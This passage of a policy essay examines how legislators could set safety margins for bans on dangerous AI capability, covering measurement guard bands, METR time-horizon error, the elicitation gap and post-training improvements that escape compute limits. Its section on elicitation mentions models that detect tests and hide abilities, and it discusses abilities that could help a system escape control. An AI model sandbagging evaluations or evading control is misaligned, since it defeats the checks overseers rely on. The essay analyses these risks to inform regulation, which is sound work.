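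Clausen and Cantwell sensibly compare safety factors to the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds would leave too little time for slow reactions, four would add little benefit, and three is easy for a driver to count. They call such rules methods for making decisions rather than definitions of the right decision. A trigger level could be defensible in the same way, but there would be no record of accidents to base it on.

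### Proposals for AI so far

In mature fields, engineers may be able to look up a threshold in a technical standard that legislators have approved. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, warn that this option is not available for general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against a stable baseline, while many AI developers increasingly ask how much risk a system adds to a baseline they chose themselves. The baseline can then drift, as it can under a law that compares each model with the one before.

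The closest thing to an official margin is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow the code include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes this as quantifying a margin for gaps in testing and for the chance that someone bypasses the safeguards. Toxicologists also use separate, named reasons of this kind. But the code has no default like the toxicologists' 10, so each company has to choose its own numbers, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to choose small ones.

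In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) suggest numbers based on the risks that other industries and governments tolerate for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The maximum tolerated risk ranges from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion, and the level that regulators regard as broadly acceptable is generally a hundred times lower. They tentatively propose the same hundredfold gap between two of Anthropic's safety levels, which require increasingly strict precautions. If the higher level began at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the lower one would begin at 1 in a million, both before counting any safeguards.

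Probability has a true zero, so a hundredfold margin in risk is meaningful, unlike one on Epoch's index. But the risk from AI is hard to estimate. US aviation guidance says that failures which would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and engineers can support such a figure with tests of parts and long records of flights. No one has comparable records for an AI catastrophe. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regard present estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable. They propose that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold. This seems better because a court can check a test result more easily than an estimate of a one-in-a-million event. However, experts must still judge which capability threshold corresponds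 to the acceptable risk, and this is the hardest step.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, take that step for some dangers but not others. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they derive common thresholds from expected harm, using a model of how the harm would occur. For automated AI research, they abandon expected harm and base the threshold on the observed rate of AI progress. A rate-based threshold suits a growing hazard and doesn't require an estimate of how bad the outcome would be. But people can see an acceleration only after it has begun, so the threshold has to be far enough below the dangerous rate to leave them time to notice it and stop.

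## How measurement error sets a minimum margin

Even if everyone knew exactly where the danger started, and developers could stop the moment they reached it, a law would still need a margin. Tests are noisy, so a system that scores just below the danger level may actually be above it. The allowance for this error is the easiest part of a margin to calculate.

### The guard band

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets out the standard method laboratories use to check products against a specification. The method uses two limits. The tolerance limit applies to the true value, which nobody can observe directly. The acceptance limit applies to the instrument reading and determines whether an item passes. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band.

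Say that the true value must not exceed *L*, the reading is *y*, and the instrument's error follows a bell curve with standard deviation *u*. If the inspector knows nothing else about the item, the probability that it is over the limit is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-y}{u}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve lying below *z* standard deviations. When the reading is exactly *L*, the probability is 50%, so an inspector who passes everything up to the limit decides some cases by coin toss. To keep the risk to 5%, the reading has to be at least 1.64 standard deviations below *L*. A risk of 1% takes 2.33, and 0.1% takes 3.09. One international standard uses 2 by default, for a risk of at most 2.3%.

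Fisheries scientists do the same for fish stocks, where the danger is having too little rather than too much. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on catches in the North Atlantic, estimates the weight of adult fish below which a stock may fail to replace itself. It then sets a higher, precautionary level:

$$\text{precautionary level}=\text{limit}\times e^{1.645\sigma}$$

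Here σ is the error in the stock estimate on a logarithmic scale, because estimates tend to be wrong by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of tonnes. With σ = 0.2, an error of roughly 20%, the multiplier is *e* to the power 0.329, or 1.39. A stock with a limit of 100,000 tonnes then has a precautionary level of 139,000 tonnes, a margin of 39%. If the stock is estimated to be at that level, there is a 5% chance that the true stock is below the limit.

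Errors in time horizons are also ratios, so this version suits them. Because the danger lies above the limit, a legislator would divide by 1.39 instead of multiplying by it. If σ were 0.2 and control failed at a horizon of 100 hours, the trigger level T would be 72 hours.

A guard band can also sit above a limit, so that enforcers act only when they are confident that the limit was exceeded. OIML gives the example of a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour and a radar with an error of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only from 107 kilometres an hour. The same applies to a criminal ban on AI. If the offence is actually exceeding T, and a court wants 95% confidence, prosecutors can act only on scores at least 1.645 standard deviations above T. To catch 95% of systems at the danger level, the legislature then has to set T 3.29 standard deviations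 below that level, twice as far as before.

It can avoid allowing for the error twice by making it an offence to go ahead without a passing score. Prosecutors would then need to prove only the test result, and doubt about the true value would count against the developer.

### Misses and false alarms

A guard band reduces misses, in which a forbidden item passes, but increases false alarms, in which a permitted item fails. OIML gives the example of a factory where a tenth of the resistors are out of specification and the inspectors use a narrow guard band of half a standard deviation. Out of every 100 resistors, they correctly pass 83, correctly reject 9, wrongly pass 1 and wrongly reject 7, so nearly half of the resistors they reject are good.

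Wasting seven resistors does little harm, but either kind of mistake would do far more harm under an AI ban. OIML treats the balance between the two kinds as a policy decision rather than a measurement question.

The number of mistakes also depends on how many items come close to the limit, where a test is most likely to give the wrong answer. A resistor factory aims for the middle of the permitted range, but an AI company would probably aim for just under the limit, because the most capable legal system is the most valuable one. The company could further improve its chances by taking several tests and reporting only the best result. With a 5% guard band, a system exactly at the danger level has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a single test, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 independent tests. The law therefore has to name the test in advance or count every result.

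### How large the error is for AI

According to the title of METR's November 2026 measurements, capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that should take people far longer than METR's earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models at the top of the new scale, with a horizon of about a working week.

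The old tasks could not have supported that estimate. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report. In May, METR added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and a working week is 40 hours.

Measurement error was already large in late 2025, when METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, or about 3.5 doublings. At METR's latest doubling rate, that is about a year of progress.

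Scores for the same models also changed when METR revised its methods. In January 2026 it switched to a larger set of tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and the one for GPT-5 by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to that of the second GPT-4 version became 3.6 times as large. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed older ones less. It warned that results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models approached the top of the test.

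The interval for Opus 4.5 is enough to work out a guard band. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so 3.5 doublings imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. Suppose that the danger starts at a horizon of 40 hours:

| Rule | Highest score that passes | Chance of passing a system truly at 40 hours | Chance of failing a system truly at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 40 hours | 50% | 1% |
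| Guard band for 5% risk | 14 hours | 5% | 28% |
| Guard band for 1% risk | 9 hours | 1% | 54% |
| 5% risk, test with half the error | 24 hours | 5% | 0.3% |

With the 5% rule, T is a little over a third of the danger level, a gap of about five months of progress at METR's latest rate. The rule would also ban more than a quarter of systems that have only a quarter of the dangerous horizon, and tightening it to 1% would ban even more of them. Only a better test would reduce both the risk of allowing a dangerous system and the risk of banning one below the danger level.

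The table makes the test look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that errors are as likely to be upward as downward. In practice, the uncertainty extends further above the estimate than below it. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is a little under half the estimate, and the upper bound is five and a half times the estimate. A regulator who judged systems by the upper bound would have had to ban Opus 4.6 under a 40-hour limit, even though the best estimate was less than a third of that limit.

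### Why the error grows near the top of a scale

A test locates a system's ability mainly through questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. On the logistic model behind time horizons, a test of *n* equally hard questions measures ability with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

where *p* is the system's chance of a right answer and ability is in log-odds. With 50 questions, the error is 0.28 for a system that gets 25 right and 1.01 for one that gets 49 right. For a system with a perfect score, the test gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound, and a ban needs the upper one.

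Tests can become saturated quickly. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A law that relied on that tier in July 2025 would have needed a new measure 14 months later.

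*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 analysis of what the model can do without writing out its reasoning first, shows how much the missing hard questions matter. On the short-answer tasks available, the model's estimated time horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail them all cut the estimate eightfold, to about 19 minutes.

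Building harder tasks would help, but long ones are expensive because people have to do them too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at each of 50 week-long tasks would take 200 working weeks, or about four years of skilled labour. Month-long tasks would take nearly 17 years. If the trend holds, the best models will go from week-long to month-long tasks in under eight months.

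METR can save money by asking experts how long a task would take instead of timing anyone, but these estimates add their own error. Of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% had no valid measured time. METR uses estimates more often for long tasks than for short ones, which is one reason Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in human times included. This widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but systematic errors made much more difference. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

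The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of these calculations. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. This is reassuring for forecasters, who care mainly about the slope, but it helps a legislator less because T is a point on the scale. Defining T relative to a named older model that takes the same test would reduce the problem, since an error common to both would cancel out. But the January revision moved the horizons of old and new models in opposite directions, so the law would also have to fix the set of tasks, and a fixed set saturates as models improve.

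### What a guard band doesn't cover

Before working out how precise a score is, a regulator has to ask whether the test measures what makes a system dangerous, a question statisticians call construct validity. Weighing a parcel a hundred times gives a very precise weight but doesn't reveal whether the parcel contains a bomb. OIML restricts its method to items with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value, and it assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it knows about. Dangerous capability in AI isn't a single property of that kind, and nobody knows how to make the corrections for it.

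METR's November update gives some reason for doubt. A computer could mark METR's older tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The update therefore included tasks that need judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised by the results, but thought much more work was needed.

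In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its capabilities index. Naam found that the horizon OpenAI measures on its own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If the two horizons do grow at such different rates, a law that converted one into the other would need a new conversion rate every few months.

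These results suggest that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in an ordinary job, but they don't necessarily exaggerate the danger. A system that designs poor evaluations might still be very good at breaking into computers, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Measuring at the usual 50% success rate could also understate the danger, because a hacking system may need to get in only once. A system that succeeds in 2% of attempts would be useless in an ordinary job, but it has about an even chance of breaking in within 35 attempts if each attempt is independent.

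A guard band can't correct for any of this, and a very precise test of the wrong ability may make a narrow margin look justified when it isn't. It would be better to test separately for each ability that could help a system escape control, and ban any system that fails one of the tests. But using more tests would also ban more harmless systems. A harmless system with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests has about a 40% chance of failing at least one, so each test would need a wider allowance for false alarms or a smaller measurement error. Even a precise test of the right ability will mislead if the system can do more than it showed during the test.

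## What testing fails to draw out of a system

An AI system may fail at a task it can do if testers phrase the task badly, leave out a tool the system needs or cut it off too early. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system does in testing and what it can do with better prompting, tools or further training.

### An error that repetition doesn't shrink

Measurement error scatters scores in both directions, so testers can reduce it by repeating the test and taking the average. The elicitation gap only ever makes a system look weaker, and repeating the same test leaves it as large as before. Timing a sprinter a hundred times in hiking boots gives a very precise figure for how fast she runs in hiking boots. (Scores can also be too high, for example if a model has seen the answers before, but that is a different fault.)

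Repeating a test can make a law less safe if the test understates what a system can do. Suppose that control fails at a time horizon of 40 hours, and that a system that would reach 40 hours with good tools reaches only 20 in the test. If the test is as noisy as METR's was for Claude Opus 4.5, a guard band for a 5% risk sets the limit at 14 hours, and the system exceeds it. Averaging a hundred independent tests cuts the error to a tenth and raises the limit to 36 hours, so the same system passes. The wider guard band happened to cover the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the 20 hours measured and the 40 the system could reach. A law therefore needs a separate allowance for this gap that doesn't shrink when the test becomes more precise.

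### Where the gap comes from

The simplest reason a test understates a system's ability is a weak prompt. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares prompts on a sample of 100 problems. GPT-4o solved 88 without help, 93 when told to work step by step, and 97 with more elaborate instructions. GPT-5 solved 97 without help, 99 when told to work step by step, and 97 with the elaborate instructions. Testers who kept the best prompt for the old model would therefore have slightly understated the new model's ability.

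The gain from working step by step fell from 5 points to 2, but the test was too easy to show whether prompts matter less as models improve. GPT-5 missed only three problems with the weaker prompt, and it solved two of them when prompted to work step by step.

Missing tools and poor scaffolding can matter much more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, results varied far more with elicitation than with model version.

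Testers may also allow too little computation per answer. OpenAI didn't repeat its safety tests for the version of GPT-5 that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, because it considered the ordinary version's results a good guide.

Refusals also hide ability, since a model that declines to explain how to make a toxin scores the same as one that doesn't know how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, on the highest settings and with the best scaffolding available. If the company plans to publish the weights, it may also train the model further before testing, since outsiders could do the same.

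Extra training can bring out skills that no prompt would. Some ways of improving a model also don't exist yet when evaluators test it. In 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out, researchers published a method of prompting models to reason step by step, so someone assessing GPT-3 at its release was unlikely to try it.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. A model that hides an ability may keep hiding it however good the prompts and tools are, so similar results from weak and strong set-ups don't prove that the tests come close to measuring its full ability. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either overcome this behaviour or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. A ban would therefore need a wider safety margin for models that are good at recognising tests, which are likely to be the most capable ones.

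### How large the gap is

An early attempt to put numbers on the gap came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that people had tested on different benchmarks, so they converted each improvement into training computation. Take a model trained with computation *C*, and measure its score with the new technique. Then estimate *C*′, the computation needed to train a model that gets the same score without it:

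$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

In one example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. Together they did better than a version with 175 billion weights, which took about 26 times as much computation to train. Training the judge took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much as before.

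Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. The extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵ on some tasks. A law meant to prevent that level of performance by capping training computation would therefore have to set the cap at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

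The qualification "on some tasks" matters because a calculator helps a model only with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. One of their extrapolations gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they considered some of these figures implausibly high. Developers have since built many of the techniques into ordinary training, so the 2023 figures are better evidence that large gaps can occur than of how large those gaps are now.

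Newer studies make the comparison directly, on the same model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
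|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gap therefore depends heavily on the test. The software benchmarks already had generous budgets, but HealthBench had a small one, and its scores still barely rose when the budget was made 600 times as large. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

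McFadyen and colleagues let models submit multiple answers to each problem, told them in half the runs whether each answer was right, and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. This method is too generous for ordinary work, where nobody marks the answers, but more realistic for hacking, because an intruder can usually tell whether an attack has worked. In a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

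The newer models generally made better use of the large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept gaining. Testers who keep the same budget across generations may therefore underestimate the abilities of each new model by more than they did the last.

A model's score can also depend on its scaffold, so testing with only one scaffold may understate what the model can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Each model used three scaffolds: a simple loop of thinking and acting, a written plan made beforehand, and separate roles for planning, acting and checking. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart, or 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault counted as failures. GPT-5.5's were only 6 points apart.

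Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder tasks the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most. The simple loop also had a different web tool, so the scaffolds may not explain the whole difference, but a regulator would want to know about a gap from either cause. A bigger limitation is that all the models ran with their reasoning mode off, though people would use it for difficult work.

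Starace also cites an earlier result in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. The logistic curve behind time horizons gives a rough estimate of how such a gap would affect a safety margin. Suppose that doubling the length of a task cuts a system's success rate from 50% to 35%. Going from 33% to 62.2% then corresponds to about two doublings of the time horizon, or about seven months of progress at METR's latest rate. If control failed at a time horizon of 40 hours, the trigger level T would have to be about 10 hours to allow for this gap, before adding any guard band.

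All these results compare set-ups that testers could have used at the same time. To set an allowance for future techniques, a legislature would want one model's scores at its release and a year or two later, then using methods invented in between. Neither McFadyen and colleagues nor Starace made that comparison.

### A lower bound where the law needs an upper one

Companies' safety policies commonly promise tests that don't underestimate what a model can do, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That promise is hard to keep, and Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 policy revision that some earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. One of its researchers later conceded that the company's testing had drawn out significantly less than its model could do, but said the model was far enough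 below the danger thresholds that better testing probably wouldn't have shown it crossing them.

This is a good argument for a margin, because the models' distance from the threshold protected people from the testers' mistake. But that distance existed because the models of the time were weak. As models approach the threshold, the same mistake becomes more dangerous unless someone deliberately keeps the distance.

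OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in the world. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, replies that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound, and suggests that a company can get one by adding a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would achieve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure for them.

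OpenAI has used a rule that works somewhat like a margin, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release.

OpenAI hasn't always treated test scores as lower bounds on capability. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes running models at their maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Maximum effort addresses only one reason tests can understate capability. A better scaffold or further training could still raise the score, so the score is a lower bound.

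A ban could adopt the "cannot rule out" rule, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a required passing score does. Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost everything, because nobody can rule out that some undiscovered technique would take a model over the threshold. The law would therefore have to specify what evidence is enough.

### The search for a ceiling

Fine-tuning gives the most informative evidence. Testers train a copy of the model on the dangerous task itself, with a generous budget, and see how good it gets. If it is still poor at breaking into networks after experts have trained it for months, an amateur is unlikely to get much more out of it with better prompts. Training may also bring out abilities that the model was hiding, since it rewards success. The result is an upper bound only for people with no more skill, money or data than the testers had, which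 is most people.

Such tests cost more than running a benchmark, and according to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, the company ignored an earlier promise to test fine-tuned versions. The tests also create, briefly and in a laboratory, what a ban is meant to prevent. A law like the British draft, which punishes deliberate improvements in hacking skill, would therefore need a clear exemption for authorised tests and strict rules for guarding or deleting the trained copy.

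Outside testers bring ideas that a company's own staff may not have. They still can't match the number of people who will try a model once it is public, as *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that policy, points out. Suppose that everyone who tries is equally skilled and works independently. If *n* teams test a model before release and *m* people try it afterwards, the chance that the best result comes after release is

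$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

With nine teams and 1,000 equally skilled users, the chance that some user beats every team's best result is 99%. Expert testers would lower that chance, but it doesn't measure how much better the user's result would be. The spread of the teams' results gives some indication. If nine good teams using different methods all get similar results, the next record will probably be only a little better, but if one team does far better than the other eight, there may be much more to find.

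Retesting at fixed intervals, as some companies have promised, catches techniques that didn't exist the first time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that better scaffolding can make existing safeguards inadequate even if the model hasn't changed. But a retest is useful only if someone can still restrict the model when it does worse than expected on safety or better than expected on hacking.

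### How much to allow for unknown techniques

An allowance for techniques nobody has invented has no natural limit. If one undiscovered method might double a system's time horizon, ten might multiply it by a thousand, and a cautious enough regulator could use that possibility to ban any model. Hansson's lifeboat argument has the same weakness.

The best reply is to limit the period the allowance covers. As long as a developer keeps control of a model, the margin only has to cover what people might discover before the next test and during the time it then takes to restrict the model. Suppose, for illustration, that better elicitation doubles an unchanged model's horizon every year, and that control fails at a horizon of 40 hours. If the developer tests every six months and needs three months to act, the allowance must cover nine months of discoveries, which puts the limit, T, at about 24 hours.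 With yearly tests, it must cover fifteen months, and T falls to about 17 hours. A developer could therefore qualify for a higher limit by testing more often.

Gains from a fixed model also seem to run out. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns from combining several techniques on the same task, and the older models on FrontierMath stopped improving long before they had used up their budgets. A new kind of technique might still start the gains again, so the allowance needs regular revision.

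The reply doesn't work for models whose weights are public, because nobody can withdraw them after a bad re-test. At the same assumed rate, ten years of discoveries would multiply a model's horizon by 1,024, so the limit for publishing a model's weights would be a horizon of just over two minutes, which is shorter than GPT-4's. Diminishing returns make that limit far too strict, but nobody knows by how much. A legislature could reasonably set a lower trigger level for publishing a model's weights than for running it on a company's own servers.

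## Improvement after training that no training-run rule counts

The elicitation gap is about what an unchanged model can already do. Developers also change the model, or the system around it, after the training run that an inspector checks. Many of these changes take so little computation that they would barely count toward a limit on training runs.

### Seven ways to improve a finished model

According to a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training a large language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. Using the finished model takes about two, because it skips the work of adjusting the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, that gives these rough costs:

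| Improvement | What changes | Computation (FLOP) | Does a limit per training run register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training in a small batch | The weights | 6 × 10¹⁹ for 100 million tokens | Only as one tiny run |
| Learning in use | The weights, after each task | 6 × 10¹⁵ for 10,000 tokens | Not unless each update counts as a run |
| Memory between tasks | Notes that the model reads | 2 × 10¹⁵ to read 10,000 tokens | No |
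| New tools | The software around the model | Close to zero | No |
| Longer reasoning | The length of each answer | 2 × 10¹⁸ for 10 million tokens | No |
| Many copies working together | The number of copies | 2 × 10²¹ for 1,000 copies at 10 million tokens each | No |
| Distillation into a model a tenth the size | A new model's weights | 2 × 10²⁰ to write a billion tokens, 6 × 10¹⁹ to train on them | Only the new model's small run |

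Even the thousand copies use only 1/500 of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. A developer could train the model further in more than 16,000 small batches before their combined compute reached that level, and a limit on single runs would not apply to the combined amount.

One of these methods is memory, in which an agent writes down what worked after each task and reads its notes before the next one. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this on agents with frozen weights, so comparing the weights before and after would not reveal any improvement. With a memory store, Mistral Large passed three out of four attempts at some tasks it had always failed without one, though it still failed many others.

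### Continual learning in 2026

Unlike people, language models mostly don't keep what they learn at work. Training a model on something new tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning researchers want models to keep improving from experience without this forgetting.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods for teaching Qwen3-8B, a small open model, three unrelated skills in a row: using tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method, a form of fine-tuning in which the model's previous version acts as its teacher, ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Reinforcement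 learning was best at replacing outdated facts, but unreliable rewards easily disrupted it.

Learning in the weights is still unreliable. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen3 models twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. The main model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when it was trained on one repeated statement of each fact, and 46% when it was trained on 24 varied examples per fact. Putting the fact in the prompt worked far better, with 91% correct, though the marking was more lenient. This helps explain why developers rely on written memory.

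In the same experiment, how well a fact survived depended on how the researchers taught later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the fact itself. Testing an update when a developer makes it therefore doesn't show what will remain after later updates. If the same is true of safety training, which the experiment didn't cover, a model could pass a safety test and then lose the tested behaviour through seemingly unrelated updates. The models also kept traces of facts they could no longer use, so failing a test is poor evidence that an ability is gone for good. When a model failed every question about a fact, a statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the increase in likelihood that training had given it.

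Some systems already update their weights during use. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that trains an agent on its own experience while customers use it through an ordinary chat interface. On an adversarial task, the agent forgot less and applied more of what it had learned to new situations than an agent that learned only from text in its prompt. But the leading companies' general-purpose products don't yet appear to learn this way. ChatGPT's memory, for example, stores text about the user for the model to read.

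This could change quickly. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has a commercial interest in saying so. Results from models with 4 or 8 billion weights are weak evidence either way about much larger ones, so a law written in 2026 should still allow for his being right.

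### The one-third rule

Regulators already have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines treat a changed model differently depending on who changed it.

If the original provider keeps developing a model, the European Commission treats every later version as the same model. The provider has to track the total computation over the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen "only in exceptional circumstances".

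Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Five other companies then improve it in turn, each using 30% of the original training compute, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Version | Total computation (FLOP) | Share added by the latest company |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | |
| After company 1 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| After company 2 | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| After company 3 | 11.4 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
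| After company 4 | 13.2 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| After company 5 | 15.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |

Total training compute passes 10²⁵ at the third company, but none of the five companies has used more than a third of the original's compute, so none counts as a provider under this test. The first company isn't responsible for what the others did. If one company had made all five changes itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. If "the original" means the version each company received, baseline drift lets compute grow even further without any of them becoming a provider, because five additions of 30% compound to 3.7 times the starting total.

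The Commission could close this gap in a particular case, because one third is only an indicative criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its computation. But a developer can't work out in advance whether a change is significant, as it can work out a computation count.

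Computation is also a poor guide to how much a modification matters. A modifier could combine several of the powerful techniques surveyed by Davidson and colleagues that need little computation, and stay far below the Commission's one-third threshold. A high threshold is reasonable for the Commission's rule, which decides who must write documentation and assess risks, because a low one would burden thousands of small firms. A ban that borrowed the figure would use it for a much more serious purpose.

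Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest measuring how a model's abilities change instead. Their study for the Commission's research centre scores the original and the modified model in several domains and adds up the differences:

$$d=\sum_i |C_{\text{original},i}-C_{\text{modified},i}|$$

If two updates each raise the same score by 0.4, the distance from the original is 0.8, so small steps in the same direction add up. But this measure suits a ban poorly because it counts losses as well as gains, so a model that got worse at everything could qualify as new. It also gives a 2-point gain in one domain the same weight as a half-point gain in each of four. A legislature worried about a single dangerous skill would do better to measure only the largest gain.

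### California and the draft treaty

*California SB 53* (2025) requires companies to publish safety information about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats this as a cumulative total, so a company can't avoid the requirement by splitting its training into small batches.

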